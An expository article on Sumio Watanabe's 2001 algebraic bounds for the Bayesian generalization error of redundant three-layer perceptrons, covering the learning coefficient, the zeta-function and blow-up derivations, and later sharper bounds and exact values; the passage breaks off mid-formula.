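# Watanabe's 2001 algebraic bounds on Bayesian generalization in three-layer perceptrons

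## Why a network with spare hidden units breaks the usual theory

Watanabe's algebraic bounds are upper limits on the average prediction error of a neural network that learns by Bayesian inference. They apply to networks with one hidden layer and more hidden units than the task needs, and they are lower than the error classical statistics predicts for a model with the same number of parameters. Sumio Watanabe derived them at the Tokyo Institute of Technology between 1998 and 2001. *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, the long journal article of the series, appeared in Neural Computation in 2001. The method uses algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. The field that grew out of this method is now called singular learning theory, and Watanabe lists the discovery of these algebraic structures as his main research achievement in a curriculum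 vitae.

### The network and its prediction error

A three-layer perceptron takes a vector x of M inputs, passes it through H hidden units and returns N outputs. The version that Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, analysed for the NIPS conference of 2000 computes, with tanh as the hidden units' response,

f(x, w) = a₁ tanh(b₁·x + c₁) + … + a_H tanh(b_H·x + c_H).

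Each hidden unit h has a vector a_h of N output weights, a vector b_h of M input weights and a bias c_h. The weights and biases of all H units make up the parameter w, which has dimension d = H(M + N + 1). Several papers in the series leave out the biases, which reduces d to H(M + N).

The statistical model assumes that the observed output y equals f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise with a known variance of 1, so the probability density p(y|x, w) is proportional to exp(−‖y − f(x, w)‖²/2). The training data are n independent pairs (x, y) drawn from the true distribution q.

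A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over w instead of settling on one value. It multiplies a prior density φ(w) by the likelihood of the data, p(y₁|x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ|xₙ, w), then divides by Zₙ, the integral of that product over all w, to get the posterior density. Zₙ is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model and prior assign to the observed outputs before any are seen. To predict the output for a new x, the learner averages p(y|x, w) over the posterior.

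Two quantities measure how well Bayesian prediction works. The generalization error G(n) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian prediction. It is log q(y|x) minus the log of the predicted density, averaged over new pairs and over training sets of size n, and it is zero only if the prediction is exactly right. The stochastic complexity F(n), which physicists call a free energy, is the average of −log Zₙ minus nS, where S is the entropy of the true distribution of y given x. Subtracting nS removes the part of −log Zₙ that comes from noise, which no learner could avoid.

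One line of algebra ties the two together. Averaging the next likelihood factor over the posterior gives Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ, so the predicted density of the next output is a ratio of marginal likelihoods. Take minus the logarithm of both sides, add log q for the same output, and average over all the data. The left side becomes G(n) and the right side becomes a difference of stochastic complexities:

G(n) = F(n+1) − F(n).

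The identity is exact and holds for any model, any true distribution and any n, as Watanabe (2026) stresses in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, a restatement of the theory. Since F(0) = 0, F(n) is the sum of all the prediction errors made in going from no data to n samples. We can therefore learn a good deal about G from how F grows, and F is easier to study because it is the logarithm of a single integral.

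### The law for regular models

Classical theory covers regular models, in which only one parameter value w₀ produces the true distribution and the Fisher information matrix at w₀ is positive definite. Each entry of this d × d matrix is the average product of the derivatives of log p with respect to a pair of parameters. If the matrix is positive definite, a small step away from w₀ in any direction changes the distribution to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular.

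For regular models, n·G(n) tends to d/2, and F(n) − (d/2) log n tends to a constant. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, dates the proof of these results to between 1920 and 1940.

The reasoning behind it matters for what follows. Write K(w) for the loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to p(·|w). It is zero at w₀ and positive everywhere else, so near w₀ it looks like a quadratic bowl whose curvature is the Fisher information matrix I:

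K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I (w − w₀).

With n samples, the posterior weight of w is roughly φ(w) exp(−nK(w)), a Gaussian bump whose width shrinks as 1/√n in each of the d directions. Its integral is about φ(w₀)(2π/n)^(d/2)/√det I, and the negative logarithm of this integral is (d/2) log n plus a constant. Sampling noise shifts the centre of the bump slightly and adds only a bounded amount to F on average. The identity then gives G(n) ≈ (d/2)(log(n+1) − log n) ≈ d/(2n).

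Under this law, each parameter adds 1/(2n) to the error, whatever its role. A network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 240 parameters, so its error after 10,000 samples would be 120/10,000, or 0.012, even if five hidden units were enough to represent the truth. AIC and BIC, the two standard criteria for choosing between models, rely on the same quadratic approximation. BIC penalizes a model's size by (d/2) log n. Kurumadani (2026) notes in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* that neither criterion applies directly to neural networks, because their Fisher information matrix can fail to be positive definite.

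### Two lines that cross

The smallest network is enough to see the failure. Take one input, one hidden unit, one output and no bias, so that the model is y = a·tanh(bx) plus noise, and suppose that the true function is zero: the output is pure noise. The loss is

K(a, b) = ½ a² E[tanh²(bx)],

where E is the average over the inputs. It vanishes if a = 0, whatever b is, and it vanishes if b = 0, whatever a is. So the correct parameters form two whole lines in the (a, b) plane, and the lines cross at the origin. Away from the origin the set of correct parameters is locally a smooth curve. At the crossing it is not, and geometers call such a point a singularity.

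The derivatives of the network's output are tanh(bx) with respect to a, and a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx)) with respect to b. The derivative with respect to b is zero on the line a = 0, and the derivative with respect to a is zero on the line b = 0. Moving along either line therefore leaves the output unchanged, and the Fisher information matrix has rank 1 there, except at the origin, where both derivatives are zero and so is the matrix. For small a and b the loss behaves like ½a²b²E[x²], which has degree four and no quadratic part.

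Many more parameters are nearly right under such a loss. Suppose the inputs have unit variance, the prior is uniform on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is approximately ½a²b². The loss is then below 0.00005 where |ab| < 0.01, which is about 5.6 per cent of the square. For an ordinary bowl, ½(a² + b²), the region is a disc of radius 0.01, about 0.008 per cent of the square and some 700 times smaller. With 20,000 samples, 0.00005 is 1/n, roughly the loss at which a parameter starts to be distinguishable from the truth. As n grows, the share of parameters with a loss below 1/n shrinks like 1/n for the bowl, but only like (log n)/√n for the crossing lines. F(n) is roughly minus the logarithm of that share, so it grows like log n for the bowl and, up to a smaller correction, like ½ log n for the crossing lines.

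So the two-parameter network has the same leading-order error as it would if b were fixed at a nonzero value and only a could vary. In that case, the loss would be an exact parabola in a, and the regular law with d = 1 would give an error of 1/(2n).

### When the matrix is degenerate in larger networks

Watanabe's NIPS 2000 paper states the general rule for three-layer perceptrons of any size: the Fisher information matrix is singular at w if and only if a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function. For tanh units without biases, this happens if some unit has a_h = 0 or b_h = 0, or if two units have input weights that agree up to sign, so that one unit could replace both. If the hidden units have biases c_h, the "only if" has an exception. A unit with b_h = 0 and c_h ≠ 0 contributes a constant, and many pairs (a_h, c_h) give the same constant, so the matrix is singular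 even if no smaller network could compute the function. A separate output bias removes the exception because it could absorb the constant.

The usual theory fails when the correct parameters form continuous sets. Symmetry alone does not cause this. Swapping two hidden units, or flipping the signs of both a_h and b_h, leaves the function of a tanh network unchanged, so even a network with no spare units has many correct parameters. But these are isolated points, each at the bottom of its own bowl, and a finite number of equal bowls changes F(n) only by a constant.

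With two hidden units, no biases and a true function of zero, the connected set of parameters that produce the true function is already intricate. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe's NIPS 1999 paper, describes this set with two polynomial equations, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 and a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = 0. Either each unit outputs zero by itself, which can happen in four ways, or the two units cancel each other, which can happen in two. These six cases correspond to six planes in the four-dimensional parameter space, all passing through the origin.

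The matrix's rank shows how much of a larger network is affected. Kurumadani considers parameters at which the H₀ hidden units that the truth requires are in place and all the weights of the spare units are zero. Without biases, the rank there is (M + N)H₀. For 10 inputs, one output and 20 hidden units of which five are needed, the rank is 55 out of 220, so the loss has no curvature in the other 165 directions. Ignoring those directions does not repair the regular argument, because the loss still rises along many combinations of them, only more slowly than a quadratic. How fast it rises there determines how large F(n) is.

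### Watanabe's question and the answer

At NIPS 1999, Watanabe proved a formula for F(n) that holds even when the correct parameters form a set with singularities instead of a point. If the model can represent the true distribution, F(n) equals λ log n − (m − 1) log log n up to a bounded term, where λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and d. The proof assumes a smooth prior that is zero outside a bounded region, and a log-likelihood that is analytic in the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near each point. If the prior is positive at the correct parameters, λ is at most d/2, with λ = d/2 and m = 1 in the regular case. The learning coefficient λ replaces half the parameter count, and the error G(n) is about λ/n. Both λ and m depend on the geometry of the loss near its zeros, through the poles of a zeta function built from the loss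 and the prior. In the two-unit example, λ is 2/3, whereas d/2 is 2. For three-layer perceptrons, the NIPS 2000 paper gives an explicit upper bound on λ. These results apply to the Bayesian average over parameters and don't guarantee a similarly small error for the single parameter that fits the data best.

### From 1998 to 2001

The results appeared in several papers that overlapped considerably. The first, published in Japanese in the IEICE Transactions in 1998, covered the generalization error of a layered model under Bayesian estimation; an English version followed in 2000. The 1998 paper supplied the step that replaces the two-unit network's loss near the origin with a polynomial. The general theorem on F(n) followed in 1999. Watanabe presented it in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) at the conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory, noting that 2λ equals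 the number of parameters in regular models and is smaller in neural networks. Watanabe also presented it in *Algebraic analysis for neural network learning* (1999) at an IEEE conference on systems and cybernetics, and the NIPS 1999 paper set out the proof with the two-unit example. The NIPS 2000 paper added the bound for perceptrons and considered true distributions that the network cannot represent exactly.

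The 35-page Neural Computation article followed in April 2001, and two more journal papers came later that year. *Algebraic Geometrical Methods for Hierarchical Learning Machines*, in Neural Networks, is a standard reference for the general method, and *Learning Efficiency of Redundant Neural Networks in Bayesian Estimation*, in IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks, contains a sharper bound for perceptrons.

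The theorem fixes F(n) only up to a bounded term, which can change by more than λ/n from one n to the next. The NIPS papers therefore give the form of G(n) only on the assumption that it has an asymptotic expansion. Watanabe's *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, the database of Japan's public research grants, still lists a rigorous derivation of the error's asymptotic form as future work, along with computing the accuracy of concrete models. By 2006 Watanabe could state a theorem that n times the average generalization error converges to λ, under a further condition on the tails of the log-likelihood ratio.

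## Deriving the bound: from the loss to the learning coefficient

### Removing the randomness of the data

In precise form, the theorem that Watanabe proved at NIPS 1999 is that some constant C satisfies

|F(n) − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n| < C

for every n from 2 upwards. Besides the assumptions already listed, the proof needs the log loss, log q(y|x) − log p(y|x, w), to be continuous in the data, and its power series in w to converge within radii that stay above some positive number for all data and parameters. For tanh networks with Gaussian noise, bounded inputs are enough for this last condition. If the smoothness of the prior or the condition on the radii fails, the upper half of the inequality survives.

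F(n) is awkward because it averages a logarithm over random training sets. Let Kₙ(w) be the average log loss of w over the n training pairs, so that F(n) is the average of −log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw. The proof compares this with a quantity that contains no data at all:

F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

Jensen's inequality gives F(n) ≤ F₀(n). For a lower bound, Watanabe shows that the sampling noise, the difference between Kₙ and K, is at most A·√(K/n), where A is a random variable whose mean square stays bounded as n grows. The noise therefore shrinks near the correct parameters at least as fast as √K. Since A√(nK) is at most half of A² + nK, we have nKₙ ≥ ½nK − ½A², and so F(n) ≥ F₀(n/2) − ½E[A²]. Halving n changes λ log n only by the constant λ log 2, so F and F₀ have the same λ and m, and the rest of the derivation uses F₀.

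### Volume and the zeta function

Let V(t) be the prior probability that K(w) is below t, and let v(t) be its derivative. Then F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt, where the exponential makes the contribution from losses much larger than 1/n negligible. Suppose v(t) behaves like t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) for small t. For large n, substituting t = s/n makes the integral approximately a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. The learning coefficient λ is therefore the exponent at which V(t), the volume of nearly correct parameters, shrinks as t goes to 0, and m − 1 is the exponent of the logarithmic factor.

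Measuring that volume directly is difficult if the correct parameters form several surfaces that cross. Watanabe instead uses the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

This integral is finite for positive z. When z is negative, the integrand is large near the correct parameters, and the integral diverges once z falls to −λ. The simplest case is v(t) = t^(λ−1) on the interval from 0 to 1, where the integral equals 1/(z + λ). The integral converges only for z > −λ, but the formula is defined for every z except −λ, so it extends the function past the point of divergence. The function has a pole at −λ, meaning that it becomes infinite there. Each factor of log(1/t) in v raises the power of 1/(z + λ) by one. So the largest pole of ζ is −λ, and its order is m. For a general analytic loss, Watanabe relies on a theorem by Sato, Bernstein, Björk and Kashiwara, which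 guarantees that the extension exists and that all its poles are negative rational numbers.

The crossing lines of the one-unit network take one line. Drop the constant factors, which affect only the bounded term, and take K = a²b² with a uniform prior on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The integral splits into two equal factors:

ζ(z) = (∫₀¹ a^(2z) da)² = 1/(2z + 1)².

This has a double pole at −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The volume V(t) = √t·(1 + ½ log(1/t)) is consistent with these values. For K = a² + b², the region where K < t is a disc with area proportional to t, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

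### Reading λ off a resolution of singularities

The first of these integrals was easy because a²b² is a product of powers. Most losses are not, but we can look for a change of variables w = g(u) that turns the loss into one. This leaves ζ unchanged as long as the integrand includes the Jacobian determinant |g′(u)|, the factor by which g scales volume.

Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such coordinates exist for every analytic function that is not identically zero. It may take several overlapping patches, called charts, to cover the neighbourhood of a correct parameter. Within each chart,

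K(g(u)) = a(u) u₁^(k₁) ⋯ u_d^(k_d) and |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|,

where a(u) and b(u) are never zero. The integral then behaves like a product of one-variable integrals. Each of them, ∫₀¹ u^(kz+h) du = 1/(kz + h + 1), has its pole at z = −(h + 1)/k. Hence λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/k over all coordinates and all charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that attain it. A coordinate with k = 0 contributes no pole. Since K is never negative, the exponents k are even. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, writes them as 2k, so there the rule reads (h + 1)/(2k).

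Resolutions are built from blow-ups. The bowl a² + b² gives a simple example. Substituting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²), with Jacobian |u|. The coordinate u has k = 2 and h = 1, so its ratio is 1, which agrees with the result from the area of the disc. Here v is the slope of a line through the origin, and u is the position along it. Every point with u = 0 maps to the origin, so the blow-up replaces the origin with the set of directions through it. With v between −1 and 1, this chart covers the part of the plane where |b| ≤ |a|, and a second chart with a and b swapped covers the rest.

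The same step works in any dimension. Blowing up r coordinates means renaming one of them α and writing each of the others as α times a new coordinate. The Jacobian is then |α|^(r−1), and if the loss contains a factor α², the ratio is r/2. A quadratic loss with an isolated minimum in d dimensions therefore gives d/2, the value for regular models.

A complete resolution can take many blow-ups. Lin (2010) remarked in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* that programs for resolving singularities existed but that statistical problems were too big for them.

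### Two tanh units

The network a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x), with a true function of zero, is small enough to work by hand. Near the origin its loss is equivalent, up to constant factors, to

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² + (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)².

The two brackets come from the x and x³ terms of the Taylor series for tanh. In the NIPS 1999 paper Watanabe gives a coordinate change that combines several blow-ups. With the new coordinates renamed p, q, r and s, it is

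a₁ = p, b₁ = q³s − qrs, a₂ = prs, b₂ = q.

In the first bracket the terms with r cancel, which leaves pq³s. The second bracket becomes pq³s·(r + s²(q² − r)³). The loss is therefore

p²q⁶s² · [1 + (r + s²(q² − r)³)²],

and the factor in square brackets is never below 1, so the rest is the product of powers that we wanted.

For the Jacobian, note that a₁ and b₂ are simply p and q. Only the derivatives of b₁ and a₂ with respect to r and s remain:

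(∂b₁/∂r)(∂a₂/∂s) − (∂b₁/∂s)(∂a₂/∂r) = (−qs)(pr) − (q³ − qr)(ps) = −pq³s.

Its absolute value is |pq³s|, and the exponents are as follows.

| Coordinate | k, exponent in the loss | h, exponent in the Jacobian | (h + 1)/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| q | 6 | 3 | 2/3 |
| r | 0 | 0 | no pole |
| s | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum is 2/3, attained once, so m = 1. One chart proves only that λ is at most 2/3, but the exact formula for networks with one input and one output, which Watanabe quotes in the 2026 paper, also gives 2/3. This is a third of the regular value.

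The 2/3 comes from the coordinate q, where q = 0 is the plane on which both input weights vanish. This can be seen quickly by fixing a₁ and a₂ at nonzero values of different size and looking at small b₁ and b₂. The first bracket, u = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, vanishes along one direction in the (b₁, b₂) plane. Along that direction the two units cancel to first order and leave only a cubic term, so the second bracket is proportional to v³, where v is the distance along it. The loss therefore behaves like u² + v⁶. It is below t if |u| is below roughly t^(1/2) and |v| is below roughly t^(1/6), which gives a region with area of order t^(2/3).

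### The bound for perceptrons of any size

For larger networks, a full resolution soon becomes unmanageable. In the NIPS 2000 paper, Watanabe showed that a partial one is enough for an upper bound. If a three-layer perceptron with biases has H hidden units and the truth needs H₀ of them, then

λ ≤ ½ {H₀(M + N + 1) + (H − H₀)·min(M + 1, N)}.

The prior must be positive at the correct parameters, a condition that excludes Jeffreys' prior, which vanishes at redundant ones.

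The proof relies on two properties of F₀. First, if one loss is no larger than another at every parameter value, its λ is no larger either, because at least as many parameters lie below every threshold. Second, if a loss is a sum K₁(w₁) + K₂(w₂) over separate groups of parameters with independent priors, then exp(−nK) splits into two factors, so F₀ is the sum of two terms and λ = λ₁ + λ₂.

When the true function is zero, all H hidden units are redundant, and the loss is half the mean square of Σ a_h tanh(b_h·x + c_h). Blowing up the HN output weights means calling one of them α and writing the others as α times new coordinates. The output is then proportional to α, so the loss is α²K₁ for some analytic function K₁. The Jacobian of this change of coordinates is |α|^(HN−1). The ratio for α is the Jacobian's exponent plus one, divided by the exponent of α in the loss, which gives HN/2.

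We get a second bound by blowing up the H(M + 1) input weights and biases instead. Each hidden unit then computes tanh(α·(b″·x + c″)), where b″ and c″ are the new coordinates. Because tanh(0) = 0, this is α times an analytic function, so the loss again contains the factor α². The Jacobian is |α|^(H(M+1)−1), so the ratio is H(M + 1)/2. (This second step fails as it stands for a logistic unit, which outputs 1/2 when its input is zero.) Taking the smaller of the two ratios gives λ ≤ (H/2)·min(M + 1, N).

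Neither blow-up finishes the resolution, because K₁ still has zeros, for example where units cancel each other. But on a bounded set of parameters, K₁ is at most some constant C. Replacing K₁ by C never decreases the loss, and the loss Cα² has a learning coefficient of exactly HN/2. By the comparison rule, the true λ is therefore at most HN/2. The zeros of K₁ can only add volume and lower λ. The bound also holds if a chart is left out, because the omitted region can only add nearly correct parameters. Kurumadani's 2026 bounds are upper bounds for the same reasons, because the proof follows a single chart and doesn't examine the places where a certain matrix loses rank.

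When the true function needs H₀ units, we can split the network into two groups. The first H₀ units stay near weights that reproduce the true function, and the other H − H₀ units stay near an output of zero. The network's error is the first group's error plus the second group's output. Since ‖u + v‖² ≤ 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖², the loss is at most twice the sum of two losses, one for each group. The first is the loss of an H₀-unit network with H₀(M + N + 1) parameters. Like any analytic loss, it is at most a constant times the squared distance from a correct parameter, near that parameter, so its learning coefficient is at most half the parameter count. The second is the loss for the zero-function case with H − H₀ units. By the comparison and addition properties, the full network's coefficient is at most the sum of these two coefficients, which gives the theorem.

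Each hidden unit needed to represent the true function adds (M + N + 1)/2 to the bound on λ, half the number of its parameters, as in a regular model. A spare unit has no effect on the output if its N output weights are zero, whatever its other weights are, or if its M input weights and its bias are zero, whatever its output weights are. It adds half the number of parameters in the smaller of these two sets, or min(N, M + 1)/2.

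Take the earlier example again, with M = 10, N = 1, H = 20 and H₀ = 5. Then

λ ≤ ½ (5 · 12 + 15 · 1) = 37.5.

The regular value of λ is d/2 = 120, and λ is at most 30 for a network with just the five necessary units. The bound of 37.5 makes the leading term λ/n at most 0.00375 at n = 10,000, while the regular law gives 0.012 for 20 units and 0.003 for five. The fifteen spare units add 180 parameters but raise the bound on the error only as much as 15 ordinary parameters would. In model selection, BIC's penalty of 120 log n exceeds the bound's 37.5 log n by about 760 at this sample size.

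The saving shrinks with more outputs. If the same network had 20 outputs, a spare unit would have 31 parameters and count as 11. The bound is also not exact. Without biases, M + 1 becomes M, and the bound for the two-unit network is 1, while the true value is 2/3. The bound treats spare units one at a time, so it leaves out the volume that comes from units cancelling one another. Later, sharper bounds include it.

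### From the stochastic complexity to the error

These conversions to an error use G(n) ≈ λ/n. The NIPS papers give this only on the assumption of an asymptotic expansion, because the bounded remainder in F(n) is too weak to prove it. For example, if F were constant except for a jump of λ log 2 each time n doubled, it would remain within λ log 2 of λ log n, but G(n) = F(n+1) − F(n) would be zero for almost every n and large at the jumps.

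A proof that n·G(n) has a limit was still missing. If it tends to some number c, then F(n), the sum of the errors, grows like c log n, so c must equal λ by the theorem on F. Watanabe's 2006 theorem establishes that the limit exists, and its proof is in a Japanese book of the same year. The theorem also requires the average of M(x)² exp(γM(x)²) to be finite for some γ > 0, where M(x) is the largest size that the log loss can take at data point x. Gaussian noise with bounded inputs and weights satisfies this condition because the log loss is then linear in the noise.

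Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, gives a full proof in English under different moment conditions, which also relies mainly on resolution of singularities. The normalized sampling noise, √n·(K − Kₙ)/√K, is undefined where K = 0, which is exactly where the posterior concentrates. In resolved coordinates, K is the square of a product of powers, and that product also divides the log loss. Cancelling it leaves a random function that is well defined even at the correct parameters and converges to a Gaussian process as n grows. For large n, the error multiplied by n depends only on this process. Tail bounds then ensure that the average of this scaled error also converges, and the limit is λ. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, restates the convergence and notes that its conditions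 hold in ordinary learning problems if the model contains the true distribution.

The 2007 paper also includes a numerical check on networks with linear hidden units, for which exact values of λ were already known. The networks had six inputs and six outputs, the true map needed three hidden units, and each training set had n = 500 samples. Watanabe averaged the Bayesian error over 25 training sets, approximating the posterior by random sampling. With three hidden units, the error was 0.0284, compared with a predicted λ/n of 0.027. With six, it was 0.0350, compared with a predicted 0.034. For the six-unit network, which has d = 72 parameters, d/(2n) would give 0.072.

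## Sharper bounds, exact values and numerical estimates

The simple bound ignores cancellation between spare units, so the true coefficient can grow far more slowly with network width than the bound does. *Learning efficiency of redundant neural networks in Bayesian estimation* (Watanabe, 2001) accounts for this cancellation in perceptrons without biases. It proves that F(n) is asymptotically smaller than ½{H₀(M + N) + R} log n, where R depends on M, N and the number of spare units and is far smaller than the number of redundant parameters. The formulas below also leave out biases, except in the ReLU results.

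### The growing index

Watanabe restated the sharper bound in July 2026 for a true function of zero. The bound is based on a trade between input weights and output weights.

Suppose every input weight has size at most n^(−t), for some t between 0 and 1. There are HM input weights, so the prior probability of this region is of order n^(−HMt), which adds HMt to the coefficient. But smaller input weights make it easier to keep the output near zero. Expanding tanh(b·x) gives monomials of odd degree in the inputs, and a monomial of degree p carries a factor of order n^(−pt). For each output, one combination of the output weights multiplies that monomial. This combination must be smaller than about n^(−(1/2 − pt)) to keep the loss below about 1/n. The restriction adds 1/2 − pt to the coefficient, or nothing once pt reaches 1/2.

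Each output has H weights, so at most H monomials count, starting with the lowest degrees. Adding the contributions and choosing the best t gives λ ≤ Λ, where

Λ = min over t of { HMt + (N/2) · max over h of (h − Δ(h)t) }.

The growing index Δ(h) is twice the total degree of the first h odd-degree monomials, and taking the maximum over h keeps only the monomials that increase the expression. The proof derives the same expression by integrating exactly over the output weights, which is possible because the network is linear in them.

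With one input, the monomials are x, x³, x⁵ and so on, and Δ(h) = 2(1 + 3 + 5 + …) = 2h². If h can take any positive value, the maximum of h − 2h²t is 1/(8t). Minimizing Ht + N/(16t) over t then gives √(HN)/2. The bound grows as the square root of the width, while the parameter count grows linearly with it.

### A budget for spare units

The bound that Kurumadani published in March 2026 comes from a chain of blow-ups, but it can be computed by counting pairs, each made up of one output and one monomial in the inputs. The pairs are counted in increasing order of the monomial's degree. The count stops when the degrees add up to M(H − H₀), the number of input weights of the spare units, or when the count reaches N(H − H₀), the number of their output weights, whichever comes first. The last pair may be counted as a fraction, with its degree scaled by the same fraction. The final count, plus (M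 + N)H₀ for the necessary units, is an upper bound on 2λ.

In these terms, the simple bound assumes that every item takes 1 from the budget, so the number of items obtained is the smaller of the budget and the demand. Using the actual amounts changes the bound only if the items that take 1 run out before the budget is used up or the demand is met. For example, suppose a network has 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 20 hidden units, five of which are needed. The 15 spare units have a budget of 150 and a demand of 150. The 100 items that take 1 each leave 50 in the budget, enough for 16⅔ cubic items that take 3 each. The bound on λ falls from 125 to about 108. With only one output, the demand is 15, which the budget covers, so both methods give 35.

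For tanh units and a true function that is identically zero, this is the same bound as Λ. Minimizing over t is the dual of the shopping problem and gives the smallest upper bound on the value attainable within the budget.

Kurumadani's version also covers other activation functions, because it uses the orders of the derivatives that are nonzero at zero. For tanh these orders are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. For swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), and for x·Φ(x), where Φ is the normal distribution function, they are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. For eˣ − 1 they are all the positive whole numbers. With one input, one output and four spare units, the calculation counts how many orders, starting from the smallest, add up to 4, including a fraction of the last one if needed. The count is 2 for tanh, 2.25 for swish and 2.33 for eˣ − 1. A smaller count gives a lower bound, so tanh has the lowest of the three. The activation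 function has to be analytic and zero at zero, and the functions that the units contribute have to be linearly independent. Polynomial activations qualify only if the true function is zero.

A spare unit can also copy a necessary unit instead of vanishing, and Kurumadani works out this case for one input. The necessary unit already accounts for small first-order changes, so with one output the first increase of 1/2 in λ takes 2 copies, and later increases of 1/2 take 3, 4, 5 and so on. A single copy is half of the 2 needed, so it adds 1/4 to λ, whereas a single vanishing unit adds 1/2. For tanh, copying gives the smaller bound for up to eight spare units. The bounds are equal at nine, because three increases take either 2 + 3 + 4 copies or 1 + 3 + 5 vanishing units. Beyond nine, vanishing gives the smaller bound.

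### Exact values

For one input, one output and a true function of zero, Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact coefficient in 2005. With k the largest whole number not above √H,

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2).

The shopping rule gives the same number. The first k items use 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k² of the total H, and the remaining H − k² covers a fraction (H − k²)/(2k + 1) of the next item.

| H | Regular value d/2 | Simple bound H/2 | √H/2 | Exact λ |
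|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

When H is a perfect square, √H/2 is the exact coefficient. Between perfect squares, the exact coefficient lies slightly below the √H/2 curve, on the straight line joining the curve's values at the neighbouring squares. The gap comes only from letting h take fractional values. For H = 2, whole values of h give the exact coefficient, Λ = 2/3. When learning the zero function, a network with 100 hidden units and 200 parameters has the same leading-order error as a regular model with 10 parameters.

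Aoyagi's *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (2019) gives the exact value for one input and any number of outputs. For tanh, this value reduces to (H + Nk(k + 1))/(4k + 2), where k is now the largest whole number not above √(H/N). The paper also resolves the zero-function case for any number of inputs and outputs, but only up to four hidden units. With two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units, its formula gives 5/3, while Kurumadani's bound is 2 and d/2 is 4, so Kurumadani's bound is not exact here.

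For networks with linear hidden units, M = N = H and a true map of zero, Kurumadani's bound is M²/2, but the exact coefficient λ is 3M²/8 for even M. The exact value is smaller because of parameters at which the input and output weight matrices both have rank M/2 and their product is zero. Near these parameters, the loss has curvature in only 3M²/4 directions, and λ is half that number. Kurumadani's proof does not cover these parameters.

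ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, need separate treatment because ReLU has a kink at zero and so isn't analytic. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, splits the input space into regions according to which units are active, so the network is linear within each region. After removing units that are never active, Aoyagi obtains λ for a three-layer ReLU network as a sum of linear-network coefficients, one for each group of hidden units. For deeper networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove an upper bound on the coefficient of log n that does not grow when the network has more layers than the true function needs.

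A search of papers up to December 2026 found no exact formula for tanh networks with several inputs, several outputs and any number of hidden units. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) describe exact results as limited to special cases. Their algorithm handles any polynomial loss with two parameters. It plots each monomial's exponents as a point, draws the boundary of the region above and to the right of the points, and finds where the diagonal crosses it. In suitable coordinates, which the algorithm finds in finitely many steps, a crossing at (δ, δ) means that λ = 1/δ. The crossing-lines loss a²b² has the single point (2, 2), so λ = 1/2.

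The newest exact result in the search is in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026), which studies polynomial networks without spare units, where the function computed requires the whole architecture. Let D be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the network's continuous symmetries, such as rescaling one layer and undoing it in the next. If the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has rank D at every correct parameter, then λ = D/2, even where the set of functions itself has a singularity. If the rank drops to r at a correct parameter inside the parameter region, then λ is at most (D + r)/4. So the coefficient can be smaller than D/2 even without spare units, but a singularity in the set of functions is not enough to make it smaller.

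### Fixed and trained input weights

Watanabe's July 2026 paper uses the growing index to compare two ways of learning the zero function. In the first, the input weights are random and fixed, and the learner infers only the output weights. In the second, the learner infers both sets of weights. The inputs are uniform on a cube and all weights have Gaussian priors.

With fixed input weights, the network is linear in its HN remaining parameters, so it is a regular model with an error of about HN/(2n). Inferring the input weights as well adds HM parameters but never increases F(n) relative to its average over random fixed weights. This is because the marginal likelihood of the trained network is the average of the marginal likelihoods for fixed weights, and by Jensen's inequality the negative logarithm of an average is at most the average of the negative logarithms. This inequality holds for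 every true distribution and every n. If the gap in F also never shrinks as n grows, the trained network's error is no larger than the average error with fixed weights.

For the size of the gap, Watanabe simplifies Λ for very wide networks and obtains an error of at most

α(M) · H^(M/(M+1)) · N^(1/(M+1)) / n, with α(M) = (M/2) · (2/(M − 1)!)^(1/(M+1)),

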